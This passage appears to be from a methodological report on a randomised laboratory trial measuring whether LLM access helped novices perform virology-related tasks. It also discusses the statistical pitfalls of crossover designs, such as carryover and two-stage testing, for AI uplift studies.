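Hong and colleagues report Active Site's trial of 153 novices, with 77 in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025. Active Site calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field. The Los Alamos researchers had already randomised their ten employees and published the result two months earlier, although Hindustan Times calls Active Site's trial the first to measure uplift in a laboratory.

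In a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, someone who helped run the trial puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says that four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. The cost is within the range of leading biology benchmarks, two of which METR estimates at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, though a benchmark can be run again on the next model for very little.

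Participants attempted five tasks: micropipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid accurately), cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. The middle three formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and the use of LLMs. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as time allowed.

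An independent statistician randomised people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions, and the two arms worked in different rooms. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples but did not judge them. The other staff received samples from both arms mixed together and scored them with instruments or by checking genetic sequences against a reference. This left little room for opinion, unlike the expert ratings in the planning trials.

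### The main result and the individual tasks

The table sets the primary outcome, completion of the whole core sequence, beside the results for the individual tasks.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
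| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks but completed the sequence slightly less often, because the sequence required the same person to succeed at all three core tasks. In the AI arm, 14 people produced the virus, but only 4 of them also succeeded at the other two core tasks. In the control arm, 9 people produced the virus, and 5 of them succeeded at the other two. With numbers this small, the order of the arms means very little. One more completion in the AI arm and one fewer in the control arm would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.23.

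Cell culture gives the strongest sign of a benefit, but its p-value of 0.059 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, even before correcting for testing several tasks. Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis restricted to the 128 people who met their attendance rule, which for most meant coming to at least 35 sessions. In that group, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the controls succeeded (p = 0.025). But attendance came after randomisation, so the attendees in the two arms may not be comparable. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks that Hong and colleagues registered as secondary outcomes would also lower the threshold to 0.0125, which neither p-value meets.

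The AI arm was also faster at cell culture. Hong and colleagues compared the average number of days participants spent before succeeding, counting the full study period for those who never did. The average was about 33 days with AI and 39 without, a difference of 6 days (95% interval 1 to 11). This measure combines speed with the success rate, so it is not independent of the 68.8% and 55.3% success rates. Among those who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three with AI and four without.

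Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that LLM access "did improve" performance in cell culture, which is somewhat stronger than their main analysis supports. It is reasonable to think that AI probably helped, but the trial did not establish this by the standard the researchers had set beforehand.

They found no type of participant for whom the AI was clearly more or less useful. They could check this only for cell culture, where enough people had succeeded, and a trial of this size has little power to detect such differences. The odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score on a test of nonverbal reasoning, which makes reasoning ability a better predictor of success than which arm someone was in.

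### The pooled estimate

Because so few people finished the hard tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian statistical model to all five tasks at once. A Bayesian model starts from a stated assumption about which effects are plausible (the prior) and updates it with the data. The prior here was deliberately loose and only made extreme effects unlikely.

The model includes a skill level for each participant and a difficulty level for each task. It allows the AI's effect to differ across the five tasks but treats the effects as related, so an apparent benefit in cell culture also raises the estimated benefit in virus production. This method, called partial pooling, makes the estimates more stable when successes are rare.

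For the core sequence, the statistical model's estimate of the risk ratio was 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). Hong and colleagues then used the model to predict how new participants would do on a new task of the same general kind. The estimated ratio was 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the AI would help at all.

Two of the intervals share an upper end of 2.62 by coincidence. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is a confidence interval for the primary outcome, completing the core sequence, and is calculated directly from the nine people who completed it. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is a credible interval for a single hypothetical task, meaning that the ratio has a 95% chance of lying inside it if the model and its prior are right. Active Site's summary for a general audience gives a third range, from 0.69 to 2.4, which appears to be the model's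 interval for the core sequence.

The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the preregistered result, partly because the researchers decided on the pooled analysis after seeing that the main comparison had too few successes to be informative. They tried four models and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. All four gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring, but the researchers could still have pooled different tasks or not pooled at all.

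Of the 279 successes on individual tasks in the trial, 217 were in micropipetting and cell culture. The statistical model's estimate for the harder tasks therefore depends partly on results from these easier ones, and assumes that AI has related effects on both. Molecular cloning gives some reason to doubt this, since the AI arm did slightly worse there. If the AI is good at explaining routine procedures but bad at analysing genetic sequences, an average across both would be a poor estimate of its effect on either.

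The trial's evidence suggests a small benefit, with odds of about six to one under the model that there was any benefit. But those odds concern only the direction of the effect, and the model was chosen late, so it would be a mistake to quote 1.42 as the trial's finding.

### Counting steps

Hong and colleagues had also registered a milestone for each task, which marked partial success. On three of the four tasks after micropipetting, more people in the AI arm reached it. The largest gap in percentage points was in cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), and the largest ratio was in RNA quantification (18.2% against 9.2%). None of these differences was significant. In virus production, 13% of each arm reached the milestone. In the AI arm, 14 people met the standard for full success but only 10 reached the milestone, which was possible because the two standards measured different properties of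 the sample.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers divided the same four tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to full success. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of molecular cloning. Active Site's summary reports 16 of 17, probably because it counts only the three core tasks, which have 17 steps in total.

The AI arm's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are far from independent. If they were independent coin flips, a result this lopsided in the AI's favour would occur about once in 180,000 tries. But the same 153 people appear at every step, and nobody can reach the fourth step of a task without passing the third. If a few more people in the AI arm start a task, the arm can stay ahead at every later step even if the AI gives no further help.

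A second model allows for this by using only the furthest step each participant reached. For each task, it estimates an odds ratio for getting further with AI. The probability that this ratio is above 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. The model also assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step, which is doubtful, because a chatbot can help someone start a task or request materials in minutes but can't help them keep cells alive for weeks that quickly.

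In the cloning task, people in the AI arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than controls did, but the two arms arrived at correct requests at similar rates. A step-by-step analysis can therefore show faster early progress without any improvement in the final laboratory result. It still usefully supplements the main result, because people who get further may succeed if they have more than eight weeks.

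### Why the trial had so little power

The trial was big enough for the success rates that its designers expected. The table compares their pilot simulations with what happened.

| | Control arm: expected | Control arm: actual | AI arm: expected | AI arm: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
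| Core sequence | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues write that success at cell culture was much higher than anticipated, but the control arm's rate was within about two percentage points of the figure they had used for planning. The planning errors were in the other two tasks, and the largest was in molecular cloning. In the simulations, the AI helped most with this task, with a gain of 27 points, but the actual difference was slightly negative.

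Given the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a true odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a success rate of about 12% with AI.

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. The median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it came from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who answered before they knew the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, even though they knew the work best.

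The virologists did better at predicting how much the AI would help. Their two median forecasts give a risk ratio of 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for all forecasters together. They overestimated novices' general ability more than the AI's effect. This comparison is rough because the ratio of two medians need not equal the median of the individual ratios, and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

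Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their earlier estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change seems right, because the trial ruled out only a very large effect on one set of tasks.

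### Parallel tasks, locked tasks and new models

Participants could work on several tasks at once. This resembles real laboratory work, but it makes the results for individual tasks harder to interpret because time spent on one task was not available for another. If the AI encouraged people to start more tasks, it might have improved their results on some and worsened them on others, and nobody could distinguish this effect from a difference in how useful the AI was for each task.

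Some tasks were also locked at first. Participants had to pass micropipetting before starting cell culture or cloning. Few passed early on, so on the second day the researchers introduced an easier standard for moving on. After ten days, they let everyone through. RNA quantification did not open until session 23, leaving 17 sessions for it.

The rules required participants to succeed at cell culture before producing the virus. Assuming everyone who produced the virus had done so, 14 of the 53 eligible people in the AI arm succeeded at virus production (26%), compared with 9 of the 42 eligible controls (21%), a ratio of 1.23. The overall ratio of 1.54 is this figure multiplied by the cell culture ratio of 1.25, so about half of the apparent benefit for virus production came from more people in the AI arm completing cell culture.

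Even the 1.23 is hard to interpret, because the 53 and the 42 are no longer randomised groups. If AI helped some weaker participants through cell culture, the AI arm would have entered virus production with a less able group on average, which would hide part of any benefit there. The comparison for the core sequence avoids this problem because it includes everyone from the start. Giving all participants usable cells at the start of virus production, in line with the Los Alamos suggestion about segments, would have avoided it for the individual task too.

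The models also changed during the trial. The AI arm got access to GPT-5 at session 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35. Participants therefore had GPT-5 for less than a third of the sessions, and many had settled into a way of working before it arrived. The trial estimates the effect of access to the leading models from three companies during the summer of 2025. It can't isolate the effect of any one model, and it provides only weak evidence about the effect of GPT-5.

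### What the chat logs showed

Participants in the AI arm each sent the models an average of 23 prompts per day. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think that LLMs had helped them less, while controls became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Participants in both arms called YouTube helpful more often than any other resource.

One explanation is that novices lacked the hands-on skill that biologists call tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply. Another is that the chatbots gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

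Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They were part of a team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, that used study records, laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to reconstruct what participants had done. The team concentrated on one part of the cloning task, choosing the right DNA fragments from a supplied set. This takes no manual skill and can be done entirely on a computer, so an LLM ought to be most useful there.

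Sixty of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and under the trial's original coding, 56 of those requests included the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, so the other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed at the laboratory work.

According to the notebooks, however, many participants had requested several fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each participant by what that person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 participants, only 33 used the right fragments, and 4 of those used the wrong method to join them. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

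The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues say only that it "could be as high as" 41%, because the people who chose wrongly might also have been worse at the lab work. If they had been equally good, and all 60 had received correct advice and followed it, about 25 would have completed the task. That would be 32% of the AI arm, against 18.4% of the controls, and might have changed the trial's main finding.

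That calculation favors the AI and covers only one task. The recoded figures are also limited to the AI arm. They show that many AI users went wrong before any hands-on work, but determining whether the AI made this mistake more or less common would require the same recoding for the controls. The 14 controls who completed the task evidently chose correctly without an LLM.

The recoding also slightly weakens the step-by-step analysis. At least 23 people in the AI arm received credit for requesting the correct materials but then used the wrong fragments. If controls made broad requests just as often, the comparison between arms would still be fair, but credit for this step would not reliably show that participants knew which materials were correct.

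### How much depends on skilled hands

A longer-running disagreement about what keeps novices from doing dangerous biology underlies the analysis. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have been available for decades and that the hard part is the physical work, which people learn by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. On this view, better chatbots will add little for now. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience as a defence is risky.

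The trial's results offer some support to both sides. Olvera cites pipetting as a skill that sounds simple but can take a student more than 50 attempts. In the trial, 78% of controls passed a fairly strict pipetting test without a teacher or a chatbot, and half of all controls had passed within about three days. Those who passed took a median of eight attempts. More than half of the controls also kept cells alive to the required standard. Basic skills seem easier to learn alone than the apprenticeship view implies.

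On the other hand, 17 of the 29 AI users who had chosen the right fragments and method still failed at cloning, and more than four in five participants in each arm never produced the virus. Some of these failures may have come from lack of time or from bad advice at later stages, but it is hard to believe that none came from lack of practice. Both bottlenecks are probably real, but the trial does not show how much of the failure each one caused.

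The balance matters for predicting how much uplift newer models will give. Wrong advice is a fault of the model, so better models can remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the serious errors they found in the 2025 advice, and that the older models performed much worse than the newer ones on badly written prompts. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is plausible, especially for cloning, but their evidence is about the quality of the advice, and someone still has to follow it and notice when it doesn't fit what is on the bench.

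After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change. They predicted a median success rate for the AI arm of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, or 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the transcript analysis appeared. Their forecasts for the first trial were poor, although they had erred by expecting too much of the AI.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. New evidence about them comes mainly from tests without human participants, such as the benchmark in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026. It has 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent must interpret raw experimental data. The novices in Cambridge needed similar help interpreting failed experiments, so a model that does well on such a test might have helped some of them succeed. However, the models in the 2025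 trial were also chosen for their benchmark scores, so a high score may not mean that a model would help novices in the laboratory.

A repeat would be easier to plan than the original, because the success rate for novices with only the internet has now been measured at 6.6%. METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change the overall assessment. A trial of the same size would detect an increase that large about four times in five, but it would usually miss an increase to 11%, the rate forecasters expect for 2030.

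## What changes when each person works both with and without AI

If each person works both with and without the AI, their ability affects both results, so it largely cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other.

In the simplest crossover, a randomly chosen half of the participants (the AI-first group) work with the AI in the first round and without it in the second. The other half (the control-first group) do the reverse.

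### The gain in power

Suppose scores have the same standard deviation σ with and without the AI, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between a person's two scores. If ρ is 0, knowing one score is no help in predicting the other, and the closer ρ is to 1, the more closely the two scores agree on who is better than whom. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance here is ρσ². So

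variance of one person's difference = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The average difference among *N* people therefore has a standard error of σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*N*). For separate groups of *n* people each, the standard error was σ√(2/*n*). The two are equal when *N* = *n*(1 − ρ), and since the separate groups contain 2*n* people,

people needed within-subjects = (1 − ρ)/2 × people needed between-subjects.

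The formula divides by 2 because each person supplies a score for both conditions, and it multiplies by 1 − ρ because comparing people with themselves cancels out differences in ability. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes 126 people in separate groups, but about 26 in a crossover if ρ is 0.6.

| Design | People | Sessions of work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 126 | 126 |
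| Crossover, ρ = 0 | 63 | 126 |
| Crossover, ρ = 0.3 | 44 | 88 |
| Crossover, ρ = 0.6 | 26 | 52 |
| Crossover, ρ = 0.8 | 13 | 26 |

Each person works twice, so a crossover reduces the number of sessions less than the number of people. When ρ is 0, it needs fewer people but the same total working time. Working time matters in a study like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where one round lasted eight weeks.

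Anthony Greenwald's *Within-Subjects Designs* (1976) gives the rule that a within-subjects study of *k* treatments can often reach the same power with fewer than 1/*k* as many people. Medical researchers use this saving to run very small trials. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* (Mills, Chan and colleagues, 2009) examined 116 published crossover trials and found a median of 15 participants. With ρ at 0.6, a crossover trial of 15 people can detect a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations, while a trial that splits the same 15 people into two groups can detect only differences of about 1.4 or larger.

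Researchers have to guess ρ before the study, and if they guess too high, they recruit too few people. If they recruit 26 people because they expect a correlation of 0.6 and it turns out to be 0.3, power drops from 80% to about 58%. The correlation is lower when scoring is noisy, when the tasks require different skills, or when some people benefit from the AI much more than others.

A single crossover is weak evidence of who those people are, because one pair of scores is a poor measure of one person's uplift. A participant who does much better with the AI may have had a good day or an easier task, and only repeated rounds can separate luck from a real benefit. Within-subjects designs do show how the same person responds to changing conditions. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, cite a widely used 2012 comparison of between-subjects and within-subjects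 designs by the economists Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn for this advantage.

### When the outcome is success or failure

With a pass/fail outcome, each person falls into one of four categories: success in both rounds, failure in both, success only with the AI, or success only without it. People in the first two categories had the same result both times, so they add nothing to the uplift. If *b* is the share who succeed only with the AI and *c* the share who succeed only without it, the uplift is *b* − *c*.

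McNemar's test looks only at the people whose results differed. If the AI made no difference, they would be equally likely to succeed only with it or only without it, like coin flips. The number of people needed is

*N* = [*z*α√(*b* + *c*) + *z*β√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² ÷ (*b* − *c*)²,

where *z*α and *z*β are 1.96 and 0.84 for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. For success rates of 20% without the AI and 40% with it, the answer depends on how often the same people succeed in both rounds.

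| | Succeed only with AI | Succeed only without AI | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | – | – | 158 |
| Crossover, the two results independent | 32% | 12% | 84 |
| Crossover, the same people tend to succeed twice | 24% | 4% | 53 |

In the last row, 16% of people succeed in both rounds and 56% fail in both. Among 53 participants, researchers could expect about 13 to succeed only with the AI and 2 only without it. Fifteen fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 0.7% of the time.

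The saving in participants is smaller when success is rare. The control arm in Hong and colleagues' trial had a success rate of 6.6%. Detecting a doubling of that rate with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power would take about 350 people per arm with separate groups, or about 350 in total with a crossover if each person's two results are independent. But each crossover participant would have to spend eight weeks in the laboratory twice, so the total working time would be the same.

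### What people learn from the AI

These savings depend on the first round not affecting the second. That is a fair assumption in many drug trials, because the drug wears off, but a person who has spent an afternoon with a chatbot may have learned which database to search, what order the steps go in and which mistakes to look for. Researchers can't remove that knowledge before the person works without the AI.

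Let τ (tau) be the true uplift and λ (lambda) the part of it that AI-first participants keep when they go on to work alone. Their scores without the AI are higher by λ, so comparing their two rounds gives τ − λ. Control-first participants had learned nothing from the AI when they worked without it, so their comparison gives τ. The crossover averages the two groups:

estimate = [(τ − λ) + τ] ÷ 2 = τ − λ/2.

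If the true uplift is 0.5 standard deviations and people keep half of it when they switch to working without AI (λ = 0.25), the study's estimate will be 0.375 on average. In the 26-person crossover with ρ at 0.6, power falls from about 80% to 57%, and restoring it takes about 45 people. Recruiting more people does not correct the underestimate. A study of 260 people would typically give a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.48, which is narrow but excludes the true value.

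The same problem affects success rates. Suppose 40% of people succeed with the AI, 20% succeed without it if they have never used it, and 30% succeed without it if they used it in an earlier round. The average rate without AI is then 25%, so the study reports an uplift of 15 points instead of 20 and a risk ratio of 1.6 instead of 2.

Crossover trials in medicine have the same problem, called carryover. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that when part of a drug's effect lasts into the placebo period, the placebo seems to work. In *Testing Times*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2020) writes that carryover usually biases the estimate towards no effect and so may reduce power.

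In a misuse study, this error makes a dangerous model look safer than it is, whereas in a drug trial it mostly hurts the company that wants to show its drug works. If the true uplift were 35 points and AI-first participants kept 12 of those points when they later worked without AI, the crossover estimate would be 29, just under the 30-point warning level in the sample report by McCaslin and colleagues.

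The error also grows with how much participants learn from the model. A model that gives novices a lasting skill is arguably more worrying than one that helps only during use, because they keep the skill even if the developer later closes their accounts. Yet if both models raise performance by the same amount during use, the one people learn more from will get the lower uplift estimate.

The bias from carryover has a rough limit. The statistician Andy Grieve, commenting on Senn's article, calls it extremely unlikely that carryover would be larger than the treatment effect. If λ is never more than τ, and nothing else biases the estimate downwards, the true uplift is at most twice the crossover estimate. An evaluator who wants to use a crossover to rule out a large uplift could therefore double the upper end of its confidence interval. This large correction gives up much of the precision that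 made the crossover attractive.

### When a crossover overstates uplift

A first round without the AI can also affect the second. Let κ (kappa) be its effect on people's later performance with the AI. The full formula is then

estimate = τ + (κ − λ)/2.

If κ equals λ, the two carryovers cancel. Ho and Min call this the assumption of simple carryover and stress that researchers usually can't verify it in advance. The assumption is most plausible for general practice at the task, since someone who has written one plan will probably write the next one better under either condition. But λ is normally larger than κ, because people who start with the AI also carry over what they learned from it, and the control-first group has no equivalent.

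A crossover will overstate uplift when κ is larger than λ. This can happen because people who first struggle alone find out where they get stuck, and may then ask the AI much better questions than a newcomer would. People who start with the AI and paste in its answers may learn very little. If κ is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, a crossover will estimate a true uplift of 0.5 as 0.6.

Carryover from the AI can even be negative, if people who have come to rely on it do worse alone than if they had never used it. Ho and Min illustrate such lasting harm with a hypothetical opioid painkiller. Patients who take it first suffer withdrawal during the placebo period, and that pain counts against the placebo, so the drug should look better than it is. In their example, however, the regulator concludes that the drug increases pain, which does not follow from their definitions.

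Lower effort in the round without AI also inflates the measured uplift. A participant who has just watched a chatbot produce a plan in seconds may find it tedious to write the next one without it, especially for an hourly wage. People who know they will get the AI later may save their energy for that round. Crossovers do remove one source of discouragement that affects studies with separate groups, because nobody works without AI for the whole study.

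The direction of the error therefore depends on the study. If people learn a lot from the AI and work hard in both rounds, the estimate will be too low, so a significant uplift is good evidence that the model helps, but a null result is weak evidence that it doesn't. If the notes or activity logs show people giving up quickly without the AI, the estimate may be too high, and even a positive result needs some caution.

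### Practice, fatigue and a fixed order

If everyone works without the AI first, nothing they learn from it can carry over into the control condition. But then researchers can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second attempt. *Crossover trials*, a chapter from a biostatistics course, gives the example of a headache drug. If every patient takes treatment A in one period and treatment B in the next, a change in the weather between periods could look like a difference between the treatments.

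Suppose the AI raises scores by 10 points and practice raises them by 6. If everyone uses the AI second, the measured uplift will be 16 points. If people tire instead of improving with practice, and lose 6 points in the second round, the measured uplift will be 4 points.

Randomising the order, which psychologists call counterbalancing, fixes this. With a practice effect of 6, the gap is 4 in the AI-first group and 16 in the control-first group, which average to the correct 10. Researchers should average the two group results rather than pool everyone's differences, because the groups may end up different sizes. If 15 AI-first and 11 control-first participants finish, pooling gives about 9.1 instead of 10.

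Counterbalancing works only if practice helps equally under both conditions. Greenwald gives the example of an experiment on how three levels of noise affect a motor skill. If noise disturbs beginners more than practised people, varying the order of conditions cannot separate the effects of noise and practice. The effect of AI may also depend on practice. If AI adds 10 points for people who are new to a task but only 4 for those who have done something similar once before, a crossover will produce an estimate of 7, even if practice has no effect on the average score. That is the correct average across first and second attempts, but an evaluator interested in complete novices needs the 10-point figure.

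Fatigue raises the same difficulty. When it affects both orders equally, it cancels out, though XYZ Homework's statistics textbook chapter *Within-Subjects* notes that it still adds noise and reduces power. But a tired person can still copy a good answer from a chatbot, while reading ten papers becomes much harder. Uplift would then be larger in the second round, and the average would partly reflect how tired people were.

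Dropout also affects a crossover differently. A participant who works without the AI first, fails, and never comes back has no result with it, so a comparison of each person's two scores leaves that participant out. If the AI would have helped the dropouts most, the measured uplift will be too low. Ho and Min describe a more extreme version in a cancer trial, where the sickest control patients die before the second period and the surviving controls are no longer comparable with the surviving treated patients.

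### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Because each round needs a new task, differences in difficulty can distort the result. If everyone does Task A with the AI and Task B without it, and Task A is harder, the study will understate uplift. Researchers can pilot the tasks and choose two of similar difficulty, but they will rarely match them exactly.

Researchers can also counterbalance the tasks. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) describes a planned crossover study of an AI coding assistant, with developers randomly assigned to four groups so that each task appears in both rounds and under both conditions. In the example below, the AI adds 10 points, practice adds 6, and Task A is 8 points harder than Task B.

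| First round | Second round | Score with AI minus score without |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Task A | No AI, Task B | 10 − 6 − 8 = −4 |
| AI, Task B | No AI, Task A | 10 − 6 + 8 = 12 |
| No AI, Task A | AI, Task B | 10 + 6 + 8 = 24 |
| No AI, Task B | AI, Task A | 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 |

The results of the four groups differ widely, but their average is exactly 10. The arrangement needs reasonably large groups, because with six people in each, one unusually able person noticeably affects the result. It corrects only for differences that add or subtract the same amount under both conditions. If Task B is so easy that almost everyone succeeds without help, the AI can barely improve the results on it, and the average uplift across the two tasks will be too low.

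### Guessing what the researchers expect

People who work under both conditions can easily guess what the study is about. Greenwald calls this sensitisation. In his example, an experimenter changes the lighting in a workroom to see whether it affects productivity. Workers who see the change may form a theory about its intended effect and act accordingly, whereas workers who had only seen one lighting level would probably ignore it.

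Participants in an AI study will usually guess that the researchers expect the AI to help, and may adjust their effort accordingly. People in separate groups also know whether they have the AI, but they have not worked both with and without it.

Measuring people once can change their later responses. Ho and Min discuss an experiment in which researchers told people how little of the American federal budget goes to foreign aid and asked whether that spending should rise. The estimated effect of the information depended substantially on whether people had already answered the question before hearing it. Nobody knows exactly why, but people may have wanted to seem consistent, or the repeated question may have drawn their attention to the new fact.

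Greenwald suggests hiding the treatment, either by changing it so gradually that nobody notices or by changing several irrelevant things at the same time. Researchers can't hide whether someone has a chatbot, but they can hide which one by putting two models behind the same interface under neutral names. This problem is therefore much smaller when they compare a new model with an old one.

### Breaks and unrelated tasks

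Medical researchers reduce carryover with a washout, a gap between treatments long enough for the first to wear off. Greenwald points out that this only works if the treatments' effects are not permanent. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) warns that learning and adaptation can outlast a washout. The Copilot plan includes a 15-minute break, which may help with tiredness but is far too short for people to forget what they have learned.

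A much longer break would let some knowledge fade, but a gap of several weeks gives participants more opportunity for the after-hours AI use that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. More people also drop out, and the developer may update the model before the second round.

Choosing unrelated tasks is often more effective. If the two tasks concern different areas of biology, specific facts from the AI are unlikely to transfer, though general habits such as how to search the literature still will. But people who are good at one task may not be good at the other, which lowers ρ. The tradeoff can still be worthwhile, as an example shows. The true uplift is 0.5 in both rows.

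| Choice of tasks | ρ | λ | Average estimate | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 45 |
| Largely unrelated | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 49 |

Using unrelated tasks requires four more participants but cuts the error from 0.125 to 0.025. These correlations are invented, and real ones could make the trade less favourable. Still, researchers who choose very similar tasks to maximise ρ may gain little power, because carryover shrinks the measured effect.

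Adding rounds can increase the error from carryover. If each session with the AI adds λ to people's later work without it and nothing to their later work with it, alternating over four rounds gives an average error of λ, compared with λ/2 for two rounds, because later rounds without AI follow more rounds with it. If the knowledge is equally useful under both conditions, the error stays at λ/2. In studies with many short tasks, like the one in which Zhang and colleagues had ten people alternate over two months, each extra task adds precision but may also add carryover.

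### Why testing for carryover first is unreliable

The first round can't contain carryover, so researchers might test for carryover and discard the second round if they find it. The biostatistician James Grizzle proposed such a procedure in 1965, and it later became standard textbook advice.

The researchers first average each participant's two scores. Everyone has worked once with the AI and once without, so the averages should be similar in the AI-first and control-first groups unless the order mattered. If the two groups' averages differ significantly, usually at a lenient 10% level, the researchers discard the second round and compare the groups on the first. Otherwise, they assume there was no carryover and use both rounds.

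The preliminary test has very little power. A retained gain of λ raises the AI-first group's averages by only λ/2, and because the test compares different people, differences in their ability no longer cancel out. With 26 people, ρ = 0.6 and λ = 0.25, the test will be significant about 12% of the time, compared with 10% if there is no carryover. Detecting that much carryover with 80% power would take nearly 1,300 people. A non-significant result in a study of ordinary size therefore doesn't justify assuming that there is no carryover.

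The procedure also produces false positives, which statisticians took much longer to notice. Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients with no treatment effect, no carryover and a correlation of 0.7 between periods. A 5% test should have given about 50 significant results. Using both periods gave 50, using only the first gave 53, and the two-stage procedure gave 91. In 99 of the trials, the preliminary test wrongly indicated carryover, so the procedure used only the first period, and 48 of those 99 trials gave a significant result.

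The reason is that an unlucky randomisation looks like carryover. If the AI-first group happens to contain more able people, its average over both rounds will be higher, and the preliminary test may indicate carryover. The researchers then discard the second round and compare the groups only on the first, when the abler people had the AI, so the difference in ability appears as uplift. A normal crossover analysis, which uses both rounds, would have cancelled that difference.

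In 1989, Peter Freeman found that the procedure's true false-alarm rate exceeds the stated rate even without carryover, and by much more with it. Larger samples make the problem worse, because less carryover is then needed to inflate the rate badly. He concluded that the procedure was "too potentially misleading to be of practical use". *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) describes the version for confidence intervals. Freeman also showed that these intervals can contain the true value far less often than they should.

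Researchers kept using it, and Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, was still urging them to stop more than thirty years after Freeman's paper. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, he compares testing for carryover to screening for a disease. No statistician would accept that screening helps without knowing how often the test is wrong and what happens to people afterwards, and a statistical test that decides which analysis comes next should meet the same standard.

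Senn argues in *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?* that statistical models of carryover are not a satisfactory substitute when researchers can't defend the assumption that carryover is unimportant. He adds in *The AB/BA crossover* that measuring people before each period doesn't solve the problem either. He mainly recommends an adequate washout, but a washout can't remove knowledge, so crossover studies have no reliable way to prevent carryover when people learn a lot from the AI.

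Ho and Min recommend a more modest check, comparing the estimated effect in the first round with that in the second. A large difference is a warning, but chance can produce one, and similar estimates can hide errors that offset each other. The sensible approach is to preregister one main analysis and publish the result for each round beside it, whatever they show, so that researchers cannot choose the round that gives the more convenient answer.

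Ho and Min also propose randomising people again before the second round, so that some stay in the same condition and others switch. In an ordinary crossover, nobody works with the AI twice or without it twice, so the effect of the first round is hard to separate from the effect of the second. Randomising again partly separates the two effects, but fewer people then work under both conditions.

### When to use each comparison

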